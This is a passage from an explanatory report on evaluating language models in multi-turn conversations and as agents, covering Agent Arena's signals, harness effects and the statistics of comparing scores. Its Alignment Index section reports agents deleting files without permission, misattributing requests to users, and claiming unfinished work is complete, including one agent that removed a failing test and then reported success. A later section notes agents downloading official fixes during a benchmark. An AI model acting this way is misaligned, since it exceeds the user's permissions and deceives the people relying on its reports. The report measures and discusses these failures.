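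| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5% | 76 → 53% | 36 → 15% | 76 → 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0% | 72 → 66% | 49 → 34% | 72 → 0% |

GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software repair. GPT 5.1 often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on reading files, so its zero doesn't mean that it misunderstood every request. Tack and colleagues raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which were especially likely to reach it, so the software results don't compare all the models on equal terms. The test used only 50 software tasks and 100 each for databases and web research, so differences of a few points in these three areas could be due to chance.

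Switching tasks caused most of the drop in GPT 5.5's math score. The model scored 96.0% when the user only revealed details gradually and 97.0% when the user only revised them, but two task switches alone lowered its score to 87.5%. On web research, however, revealing details gradually was enough to lower its score from 65% to 46%.

Gradual disclosure lowered math scores only slightly in Tack and colleagues' test, but Luna's score fell from 95% to 77% on Intent-Eval, which uses problems from the same source. The user in Tack and colleagues' test held back only two details, while Intent-Eval delivers the whole problem in pieces. How finely researchers divide a task can therefore affect the score as much as which model they test.

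Tack and colleagues tested whether models could track the user's current request by asking GPT 5.1 to state it after each turn. It was right 98% of the time after two new details and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. In conversations where the task switched, reminding GPT 5.5 of the current request raised its accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the task was given in one message. Some of the errors may be reasonable, because the user mentions only what has changed, so after a switch the model has to infer which earlier details still apply.

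Users also consider changes and decide against them. Ana might wonder whether Saturday would be better and then stay with Friday. Chen and colleagues inserted such exchanges into split conversations and compared them with harmless clarifications:

| What the user adds | Split conversation | One message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.4% | 91.7% |
| Two clarifications that change nothing | 51.0% | Not tested |
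| A change, which the user accepts | 49.9% | 85.1% |
| A change, which the user rejects | 47.4% | 84.2% |

A rejected change should not affect the answer, but it lowered scores by about eight points in conversation. The drop was almost as large when the proposal and the rejection were in the same message as the task, so most of this error has little to do with splitting the task across turns. Models seem to have trouble ignoring a value once the user has mentioned it. About 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content, such as Saturday in Ana's case.

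### Training on conversations

If models do worse in conversations partly because they are trained mostly on single requests, adding conversations to the training data should help. Graf and colleagues tested this on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their method, TurnWiseData, uses GPT-4.1 to write rephrased or related requests that go before an ordinary prompt. They added 10,000 of these conversations during either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, or DPO, which uses pairs of answers.

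| Training | Against its own single-turn answers | Against GPT-4, after several turns | Instruction following (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, original | 30.1% | 10.0% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuning, with conversations | 42.9% | 24.1% | 76.7% | 61.4% |
| DPO, original | 35.0% | 37.4% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| DPO, with conversations | 41.2% | 39.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% |

Fine-tuning on the conversations produced a larger gain than DPO but made the model worse at following precise instructions and answering knowledge questions. DPO mostly avoided these declines. In every case, the model's multi-turn answers still lost to its single-turn answers more often than they won.

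Much of the improvement didn't depend on having several turns, and Olmo 3 evidently benefited from more chat data of any kind. In a related fine-tuning experiment, Graf and colleagues cut each added conversation to one turn, and the win rate against the model's own answers was still 40.2%, compared with 41.9% for whole conversations. The extra turns made more difference against GPT-4, where the score was 16.9% with single turns and 20.7% with whole conversations.

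DiaTool-DPO trains a different skill, deciding when to ask the user for details and when to call a tool. Jung and colleagues started from complete requests for tool calls and made two variants of each, one with details missing, where the model should ask for them, and one with the necessary tool removed, where it should decline. They built 16,794 pairs of dialogues without human labelling. In each pair, the preferred dialogue shows the behaviour that suits the request, and the rejected one shows behaviour that suits another variant.

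Ordinary DPO compares two answers to one prompt, but these dialogues also differ in length. A dialogue that asks for missing details averages 4.1 turns, and its rejected counterpart, which guesses some or all of them, averages 2.8. Adding up the terms for each reply would favour the longer dialogue, whichever was better. Jung and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum:

```
score of a dialogue = sum over the model's replies of
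      weight × log(probability now / probability before this training)

loss = −log σ( β × (preferred score − rejected score) − margin )
```

The weights shrink for later replies and add up to 1 in each dialogue, so a long dialogue counts no more than a short one. The function σ converts the difference into a probability, β sets how strongly the difference counts, and the margin is the amount by which the preferred dialogue should beat the other.

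The trained model, based on Llama 3 8B, reached 94.8% on gathering missing information and 91% on declining requests that no tool could handle. The paper describes this as close to GPT-4o's performance and reports improvements of 44% and 9.6% over the baseline. Fine-tuning on the preferred dialogues alone also made the model better at asking and declining, but its performance on tool calls dropped by 45%. Even a simpler version of DPO avoided that drop, probably because pairs of preferred and rejected dialogues also teach the model when not to ask. Training on pairs had the same advantage with When2Call.

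Chen and colleagues tried to directly reduce the drop in performance when a task is split across a conversation. They used two copies of one model. The teacher copy is fixed and receives the complete, current task in one message, while the student copy receives the whole conversation and is trained to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. Across four models, average accuracy in conversation rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, and function calling improved by 21 points. Some scores still got worse, including Qwen3-8B's accuracy on math problems with a rejected change, which fell from 38% to 23% even though the training included such conversations.

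## Signals from real use of agents

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of extra turns, but they use tasks written by researchers. Agent Arena, a ranking that Arena launched on 4 June 2026, uses tasks that people bring themselves. Each user gives a task to one agent, which can search the web, write files and run commands in bash, a command-line program. Arena scores the session from what the user writes and clicks and from what happens when the agent uses its tools, rather than from a vote between two answers.

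Ana might ask the agent to compare fares to Oslo on three weekends and put them in a spreadsheet. The agent searches, runs a short script to sort the prices and writes the file. Ana replies that the agent ignored her budget. It fixes the spreadsheet, and she thanks it and clicks "approve". The session contains a correction, praise, an approval and commands that each worked or failed.

### How long the sessions are

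In one week around the launch, Arena recorded 128,244 sessions containing 160,480 tasks, or about 1.25 tasks per session. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, followed by research (10.8%) and planning (10.6%). Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls. About a quarter of sessions used no tools, so the rest averaged nearly 22 calls.

These numbers mostly describe steps, not turns. About 32% of sessions had at least 128,000 tokens of input by the final turn, but an agent can reach that length on a single request by reading long files. Arena's launch post doesn't give the average number of user messages. Its help page mentions that people sometimes continue for hundreds of turns, but that doesn't show what is typical. The average of 1.3 turns in Arena's early chats is a poor guide to agent sessions. It is therefore unclear whether short tests such as ToolTurns or long ones such as Hy-MultiTurn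 are closer to ordinary use.

In most of the sessions, users hand over a whole job in their opening message. After the first response, users take back control far more often than they give the agent more freedom. The simulated user in the split-task experiments does not typically do either.

### Five signals

At launch, Arena combined five measures, which it calls signals:

| Signal | How Arena scored it | What it mainly reflects |
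|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | Preference |
| Praise against complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | Preference |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | Preference over several turns |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after its own error, with a penalty for giving up | Tool use |
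| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | Tool use |

The first three signals rely on users judging work they wanted done, which is an advantage over votes on test questions. The last two signals don't require the user's opinion. A program can detect an invented tool by checking the tool's name against the list of real tools, without a reference call.

None of the five directly checks whether a valid call had the right arguments. If the agent searches for fares on the wrong Saturday, it has still called a tool that exists, and the search runs without an error. The mistake affects the score only if Ana notices it. Comparing the call with a reference would reveal the mistake.

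### Random assignment

When a session starts, Arena randomly chooses the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call, and does not tell the user which one it is. Otherwise, comparisons could be misleading. For example, people might choose an expensive model for harder jobs, which would make it look worse than it is.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with the average model. Suppose there are only two models, and Arena assigns model A more often:

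```
            sessions    successes    success rate
model A        700         420           60%
model B        300         150           50%

average model = (60% + 50%) / 2 = 55%
effect of A   = 60% − 55% = +5 points
effect of B   = 50% − 55% = −5 points
```

Pooling all 1,000 sessions would give an average of 57%, because A handled more of them. Arena's estimator weights the sessions so that each model counts equally in the average, however often Arena assigned it. Chance still affects the result, and with these numbers the 95% interval for the ten-point difference between A and B runs from about 3 to 17 points.

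Arena then averages the effects across the signals. In August 2026, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and GPT 5.6 Sol at +10.86%, in a ranking of 49 models based on almost 1.8 million sessions. A model's score can change when other models are added, even if its own behaviour does not. If the example included a third model with a 70% success rate, the average would rise to 60% and A's effect would fall from +5 points to zero.

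Random assignment makes the users and tasks similar across models, but it does not ensure that users report failures equally often. Suppose two models each complete 700 of 1,000 tasks, but the second model's failures are harder to spot:

| | Obvious failures | Hidden failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done well | 700 | 700 |
| Approvals from these users | 140 | 140 |
| Tasks done badly | 300 | 300 |
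| Disapprovals from these users | 120 | 40 |
| Approvals as a share of all clicks | 54% | 78% |

Arena's definition suggests that it leaves out tasks where the user clicked neither button. If so, the model with hidden failures scores 24 points higher, even though its work is no better. Users who wrongly approve a bad result would widen the gap. Collecting more sessions would not correct the error, because it comes from which users respond.

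When a response seems likely to fail and break the session, Arena may switch to a different model so that the user can continue. Crediting the first model with the rescued session makes it look more reliable than it was, while dropping the session removes one of its worst failures from the data.

The estimates also apply to Arena's own harness. The method also lets Arena randomize the agent's tools, prompts and other parts, but the launch rankings varied only the main model. In a separate test of 21 combinations of models and coding harnesses, Arena found that the harness could change costs significantly even when success rates were similar.

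### Two signals that ignored good work

In autumn 2026 Arena redefined two of the signals because they gave models no credit for avoiding mistakes. Steerability had counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent. A model that needed no corrections had nothing to score, while a model that made many mistakes had many chances to pass. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests for each model:

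| | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| First replies that the user corrects | 20 | 200 |
| Fixes that the user accepts | 12 | 160 |
| Old score: accepted fixes per correction | 60% | 80% |
| Satisfactory replies, including fixes | 992 of 1,020 | 960 of 1,200 |
| Simplified new score | 97% | 80% |

The careless model scores higher under the old definition, even though it leaves 40 mistakes unfixed and the careful one leaves eight. Since 30 September, Arena has scored every reply it can judge, so a good first answer now counts toward the score. The simplified score leaves out the extra weight that the actual formula gives to repeated corrections.

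The bash signal had the same flaw. Suppose a careful model makes five mistakes in 1,000 commands, and after each one it fails twice more before succeeding. A careless model makes 100 mistakes but always succeeds on the next command. The old score ranked the careless model higher because it needed one command to recover instead of three. On 12 October, Arena introduced a new score, Bash Reliability, which counts failures per command. The failure rate is 1.5% for the careful model and 10% for the careless one.

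Arena also changed how it detects failures. Its old rules sometimes treated a search that found nothing as an error and missed real errors inside chains of commands. They also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the original error. A judge model now classifies whether the agent caused an error, based on each command's purpose and result. This should be more accurate, but the signal now depends on the judge's classifications. It also no longer shows how well a model recovers, because an agent that fails once and gives up has the same number of failures as one that fails once and immediately fixes it.

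By November the overall index used four signals. Confirmed success had become Task Completion, and tool hallucination was no longer included. Arena's help page still gave the old definition of steerability, so the changelog is the better guide to what the current scores mean.

On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models using 1,064,228 sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 more than Claude Opus 5.5. The formula that turns gaps in Arena's chat ratings into win rates doesn't apply to these scores, which look similar but don't come from votes between two answers.

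Fable's overall lead came from signals other than task completion, where it scored 1,338 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,346. If the index is a plain average of the four signals, Fable must have averaged about 1,537 on the other three. Its median task also cost $33.11 and took an hour, compared with $8.60 and 26 minutes for Opus. A developer who mainly cares whether users consider the job done has little reason to pay for Fable.

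### The Alignment Index

An agent can earn approval by falsely reporting that it has finished. In its June data, Arena had already noticed agents that left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it called "bluffing". The Arena Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, counts this and two other failures. Arena defines them as follows, with examples from Ana's trip added here:

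| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action | Acting beyond the user's request or permissions | Ana asks for a list of fares, and the agent deletes her old spreadsheet. |
| False attribution | Attributing something to the user that contradicts the evidence | The agent writes that Ana asked for refundable fares only, but she never did. |
| Deceptive completion | Claiming that an unfinished task is complete | The agent reports that it checked all three weekends after checking two. |

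"Alignment" has a narrower meaning here than "preference alignment", so a dull, badly organized spreadsheet would not count as any of these failures, however much Ana disliked it.

The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and found that newer generations generally did better. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have run checks. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

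These failures are harder to detect than an invented tool. CAREFUL-Bench can identify extra destructive calls by comparing them with a reference, but Ana's request has no reference. Whoever labels the session has to work out what she permitted, then compare the agent's claims with its record of commands and files. Arena's help page defines the failures but doesn't explain how Arena finds them.

An independent study found similar behaviour outside Arena. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organization Transluce's own work. In one session, an agent removed a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The study reports a 1.8% rate of severe overselling of success in the public sessions, based on labels from judge models.

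Similar models are hard to rank when failures are this rare. If Arena's 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. At a failure rate near 1.8%, two models would have to differ by roughly 0.7 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Labelling errors also matter more when failures are rare. A judge that caught every real case but wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions would produce about one false alarm for every two correct ones. If the judge misread one developer's style of reporting more often than another's, equally honest agents could rank differently.

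### Whose work, and who measures it

Agent Arena's users chose to bring their work to a free public site without knowing which model they would get. Many of them write or debug software, and people with confidential files have good reason to stay away. Like Arena's votes, the results are therefore weaker evidence for other uses, such as an airline's agent that doesn't use a command line.

Arena also has a financial interest in its rankings. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue and that every major AI lab used the leaderboard. According to IT之家, the service's customers include model developers, so Arena may be selling evaluations to companies whose models it publicly ranks. Arena announced the Alignment Index on the same day as a $200 million funding round, and in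 the funding announcement it described itself as taking on the role of a neutral third party.

Since October, Arena has also used results from Agent Arena to promote its own product, Max, which sends each job to one of several models. Arena says Max matches the best of those models on Agent Arena at 37% lower cost.

These interests are not evidence that Arena has favoured anyone, and hiding the model's name from users limits one source of bias. But Arena also chooses the signals, their weights and the rules for labelling sessions, and the autumn changes moved many models' scores. Arena has promised to publish past scores recalculated under the new definitions, which will show how much each model gained or lost. To check the labels, outside researchers would have to read a sample of the sessions without knowing which model produced them, but those sessions contain people's private work.

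## Comparing scores from different tests

Suppose an airline is choosing a model for its booking assistant. One company reports that model A completes 72% of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and another reports 66% for model B, a difference of three tasks. Model A may be better, but the companies may have run the test differently, and a second run could reverse the order.

### What has to match

Two scores are directly comparable when only the model differs between them, so these conditions should be the same:

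| Condition | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Benchmark release | A new release may correct tasks or success criteria |
| Harness | Models get different prompts, tools and limits |
| Call decoder | A call that the decoder can't read counts as no call |
| Simulated user | Some simulators make the same task easier than others |
| Judge and opponent | Judges differ in taste, and a weaker opponent raises every win rate |
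| Attempts | The score may be one run, an average, or the best of several |
| Reasoning effort | A model may solve more tasks when it reasons for longer |
| Network access | An agent may find the answer online |

BFCL silently drops any step it can't decode, so a model that makes calls in a format the decoder can't read looks the same as one that makes no calls. When Kovalenko and Redchych ran Phi-4-mini through its registered decoder, BFCL found no calls, and the model scored 0% on all four multi-turn versions. Phi-4-mini also answered many turns with a question, so the decoder may not be the only cause. Either way, the score is poor evidence of how well the model understood the requests.

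Network access can matter even more. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave agents bugs to fix in public software projects. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Reasoning effort is hard to match across harnesses because each harness defines its own levels. Two reports may both list "high" effort even though the model had different amounts of time to reason in each test.

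### How much the harness matters

The harness is the code around a model that formats its prompts, reads its tool calls and runs the test. In September 2026, researchers from UC Berkeley and Arena published HarnessTax, which ran seven models in three coding harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that each combination of model and harness attempted the same 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, three times per task. Success rates hardly changed with the harness, but the cost of similar results differed by up to five times.

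The investor Tunguz (2026) reports in *The Harness Margin Opportunity* that none of the 42 comparisons between harnesses showed a statistically significant difference in quality. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71% less in Pi than in Claude Code.

However, 30 tasks are too few to show that the harnesses perform equally well. When Liu and Han reran models in the same harness with nothing changed, about 13% of outcomes on their hardest tasks were different. With that much variation, a comparison based on 30 tasks and three runs per harness has a margin of error of at least seven points either way, so HarnessTax could easily have missed a five-point difference.

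Liu and Han's own comparison is more informative because it includes those reruns and, for four of its seven models, at least about 400 more tasks. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. On the larger set, Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons.

There were clear exceptions, and which harness scored higher depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored eight to nine points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue responses that the output limit had cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of those two on the hardest tasks.

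Other studies found larger or more consistent effects:

- In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of tasks in Codex and 13.0% in Qwen Code. With the stronger GPT-6 Sol, the gap was only 39.0% to 32.5%.
- In *TxBench-PP* (2026), a pharmacology test, GPT models scored 5.5 points higher in Pi than in Codex. Codex never showed the models the figures that some questions depended on.
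- *How good is your harness?* concludes that choosing the best harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0 gains about as much as choosing the best model. HarnessTax used tasks from the same benchmark and found almost no effect on success.

The choice of harnesses probably explains part of this disagreement. Three polished products may perform similarly, while a wider selection will include some that are poorly suited to the test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

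None of these studies used customer service conversations, so their results are only a rough guide for the airline. Still, if models A and B ran in different harnesses, a six-point gap between their scores is weak evidence that one model is better.

### The standard error of a score

Even under identical conditions, a score depends on which tasks the designers happened to include. The standard error estimates how much it would vary across similar sets of tasks. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is

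```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

70% on 200 tasks:   √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points
70% on 50 tasks:    √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50)  = 0.065, or 6.5 points
```

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 70% on 200 tasks has an interval of roughly 64% to 76%. A tester needs four times as many tasks to halve the width of the interval.

If two models take separate sets of 200 tasks and both score near 70%, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.2²), or about 4.6 points. The gap has to be about nine points before chance is an unlikely explanation. For the airline's two models, with 50 tasks each, it would have to be about 18 points.

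### Requests from the same conversation

The formula assumes that each result is independent, which is rarely true within a conversation. If Ana's assistant misreads her departure city in the first request, it may also search from the wrong airport in the next two, so one mistake can cause three failures.

Suppose a test has 200 conversations with three requests each, and a model meets 70% of the 600 requests. Treating all 600 as independent gives a standard error of 1.9 points. But if the requests in a conversation always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 200 separate results, and the standard error would be 3.2 points. The true value is usually in between:

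```
corrected error = simple error × √( 1 + (m − 1) × r )

m = requests per conversation
r = correlation between requests in the same conversation
```

With a correlation of 0.15, the error rises from 1.9 to 2.1 points. A correlation of about that size would roughly reproduce Claude Opus 4.8's results on ToolTurns, where it completed more whole dialogues than would be expected if requests succeeded or failed independently.

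A tester can calculate the standard error without estimating the correlation. If all the conversations have the same number of requests, the tester can average the results within each conversation, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of conversations. This is a clustered standard error, with each conversation as a cluster.

Repeated attempts at the same task also form a cluster. The best agent on *τ-bench (airline, clean)* scored 83.1% on 26 tasks, which is consistent with 108 successes in 130 attempts, five per task. If the 130 results were independent, the standard error would be 3.3 points, but because they come from only 26 tasks, it could be as high as 7.3. More attempts per task give a better estimate of an agent's reliability on these tasks, but they don't show how it would handle new ones.

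Reruns also cost money, which is one reason many published scores come from a single run. Kovalenko and Redchych estimated that one pass through BFCL's 800 multi-turn conversations would cost $87 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $193 with Claude Fable 5.1.

### Comparing two runs on the same tasks

When two models take the same tasks, the tester can compare them task by task. This removes much of the uncertainty because a task that is hard for both models no longer affects the difference.

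McNemar's test does this for results that are either pass or fail. CAREFUL-Bench, the extension of BFCL's multi-turn test, provides an example with one model under two conditions. Claude Haiku 5.5 took the 800 conversations once with a scripted user that never answered questions and once with a user that did:

| | Passed with answers | Failed with answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed without answers** | 344 | 49 |
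| **Failed without answers** | 84 | 323 |

The 667 conversations with the same result both times can't show which condition is better, so the test ignores them. If the answers made no difference, each of the other 133 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 84 to 49, in either direction, is 0.003. A quick approximation uses only the two counts:

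```
(gained − lost) / √(gained + lost) = (84 − 49) / √133 = 3.03
```

A value above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual by chance alone. The improvement is 35 conversations out of 800, or 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 7.2.

Treating the two runs as separate samples would hide this result, because the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points instead of 1.4 and the p-value would be about 0.08. Pairing can also show that many changes cancel out. In the same experiment, Qwen3-8B gained 71 conversations and lost 74, so 145 verdicts changed with no sign of improvement.

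The value of 0.003 is probably a little too small, because BFCL built its four versions from the same 200 conversations. If an answer from the user helps with one version of a task, it may help with the others too. A tester could allow for this by repeatedly resampling the 200 conversations, keeping the four versions of each together.

McNemar's test can sometimes settle a comparison even without the individual results. The percentages in EverydayBench match 25 passes in Codex and 10 in Qwen Code out of 77 tasks. The evidence for Codex is weakest if the two harnesses passed none of the same tasks, so that 25 tasks passed only in Codex and 10 only in Qwen Code. Even then, the p-value would be 0.017. This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence for Codex because these were the best and worst of four harnesses, but Codex and Qwen Code almost certainly passed some of the same tasks, which would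 make the evidence stronger.

### One request or the whole conversation

Some tests report the share of requests a model meets, and others report the share of conversations in which it meets them all. If each request succeeds 70% of the time and the results are independent, then

```
all three requests succeed = 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.34
```

A model that scores 70% on a test of single requests and 34% on a test of three-request conversations may have performed equally well on both. If a conversation counts as correct only when every request in it is handled correctly, and errors are independent, a model that handles 70% of requests correctly would score about 34% on three-request conversations and under 3% on ten-request conversations.

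A per-request score can't be converted exactly into a whole-conversation score without knowing how failures cluster. A model that succeeds on 70% of requests could complete anywhere from 10% to 70% of three-request conversations without a failure. The figure is 70% if all the failures occur in the same 30% of conversations, and 10% if no conversation contains more than one failure.

Within a single test, the choice between scoring each request and scoring the whole dialogue may hardly affect the ranking. In Gholami and colleagues' results for nine agents on ToolTurns, the two rankings differed only in two swaps between adjacent agents. The choice matters much more when someone compares a whole-dialogue score from ToolTurns with a per-request score from another test.

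### Why different kinds of score can't be averaged

A developer may want to combine several results into one number, but the usual scores have different scales, and each can change for reasons unrelated to the model:

| Score | What can change it without any change in the model |
|---|---|
| Win rate | A different opponent |
| Bradley–Terry rating | Adding a constant to every rating |
| Accuracy | An easier set of tasks |
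| pass^k | A larger k |

A win rate of 50% means a model is level with its opponent, while an accuracy of 50% means it failed half its tasks. Averaging these percentages with a rating of 1,500 would give a number that depends almost entirely on the rating.

Rescaling each score so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100 doesn't solve the problem. Suppose model A has 90% accuracy and a 55% win rate, and model B has 86% and 60%. Each is best on one measure, so their rescaled averages are both 50. Now add a weak model C with 50% on both measures:

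| | Accuracy, rescaled | Win rate, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Model B | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now leads A by 20 points, although neither model has changed.

Combining accuracy with consistency can also reward an agent for failing, because an agent that fails the same tasks every time is very consistent. On the corrected airline tasks, an agent with 32.1% accuracy had an outcome consistency of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for an agent with 78.5% accuracy.

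### Comparing ranks

One alternative is to ask whether two tests put models in the same order. Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. If there are no ties among n models, then

```
Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / ( n × (n² − 1) )
```

The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. ToolTurns scored nine agents on both dialogue quality and success with requests:

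| Agent | Quality rank | Success rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 2 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 92, so ρ = 1 − 552/720, or 0.23. Kendall's τ is based on pairs of agents. Of the 36 pairs, 23 are in the same order on both lists and 13 are reversed, so τ = (23 − 13)/36, or 0.28.

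With only nine agents, removing one can change the correlation substantially. Without GPT-5.4 mini, ρ rises from 0.23 to 0.64. The 95% interval for all nine runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

The correlation also depends on which models are compared. If a tester added nine much weaker models that took places 10 to 18 in the same order on both lists, Spearman's correlation would rise to 0.91, even though the lists would disagree just as much about the original nine. A high correlation across models of very different strength is therefore little help in choosing among the best ones.

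Ranks avoid the problem of units, but they only work for models that were run on both tests, and they don't show the size of each gap. On success, Qwen3.6-27B (61.0%) is one place above Qwen3.5-397B (60.9%). GPT-4.1 mini is one place above Qwen3.6-27B, with a lead of 3.5 percentage points.

### Comparing a model with its own single-turn score

If the tasks and the scoring are the same in both conditions, as in the split-task experiments, a tester can compare a model's multi-turn score with its single-turn score. The tester still has to choose how to express the loss:

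| | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 30 | 33% |
| Model B | 50% | 30% | 20 | 40% |

Model A loses more points, but model B loses a larger share of its original score. Both calculations are correct, so a report should give the two original scores along with the loss.

A small drop in score can also result from a low starting score. GPT-5.4 mini's score on ToolTurns fell by 2.1 points from the first request to the last, the smallest drop of the nine agents, but its score on the first request was the lowest. Gholami and colleagues warn against treating the small drop as a sign of stronger multi-turn ability.

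### Fitting a common scale

Rankings and score differences are of little use for comparing two models that were not tested on any of the same benchmarks. Item response theory (IRT), which researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams, is one way to place such models on the same scale.

The research group Epoch AI uses IRT in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach. Every model has a capability, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

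```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^( −slope × (capability − difficulty) ))
```

This is close to the Bradley–Terry formula, but it compares a model with a benchmark instead of another model. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

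Here is how the scale could compare two models that took different tests. Suppose other models took both tests, and the fit gives both a slope of 0.1, with difficulties of 140 and 150:

```
model A: 73% on the easier test   capability = 140 + ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 0.1 = 150
model B: 62% on the harder test   capability = 150 + ln(0.62 / 0.38) / 0.1 = 155
```

Model B ranks higher despite its lower score. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a 90% interval for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about their capability.

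The method needs enough models scored on several of the tests. It also assumes that a single ability explains the scores, which is doubtful for chat and function calling. Two models could have the same ECI even if one were better at writing and the other at calling functions, so the airline would still need a separate test of bookings.

Faulty tasks can also distort the comparison. The curve rises towards 100%, but even a perfect agent can't reach that score if some reference answers are wrong or the simulated user makes serious mistakes. Fitting the curve to these scores may therefore overstate the test's difficulty and underestimate the best models.

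### Whether models people prefer also call functions well

The airline could skip a lot of testing if a high Arena rating reliably meant good function calling. No recent publication seems to report how well a ranking based on human votes correlates with a function-calling leaderboard, so the evidence is indirect.

ToolTurns' correlation of 0.23 is the closest available figure, but its quality scores come from a judge model rather than human votes. Ranking the nine agents by the judge's efficiency score gives a correlation with success of 0.15, while using its correctness score gives 0.60. The correlation therefore depends heavily on which part of quality the judge scores, and human voters may weigh these parts differently.

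The evidence from human participants is about individual conversations. Zhou and colleagues found a weak link between participants' verdicts and τ-bench's automatic check, but the data for that comparison came from one agent, so it can't show whether agents that people like more also pass more often on average.

Some specialized models are likely to be exceptions. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model trained for tool calls, beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 on BFCL's official multi-turn score, but people probably wouldn't prefer its answers to Sonnet's in ordinary chat.

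Across all models, the correlation between chat ratings and function-calling scores is probably positive, because newer and larger models tend to do better on both. Among the few leading models that a company would consider, it could be close to zero. A convincing study would match exact model versions on both leaderboards, include at least 30 models, and report the result for the top ten separately. Even with 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.7. Until such a study exists, a company can use chat ratings to help draw up a shortlist, but it should still test function calls directly.

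### What to report with a score

- The exact model version, reasoning effort and date of the run
- The benchmark's release and any tasks left out
- The harness, the call decoder, and whether the agent had network access
- The simulated user, the judge model and any fixed opponent
- The number of tasks and of attempts at each, and how the tester combined the attempts
- Whether the score counts requests or whole conversations
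- A 95% interval that treats each conversation or repeated task as a cluster
- For two models on the same tasks, how many tasks each passed that the other failed
- The individual results, so that others can score them again
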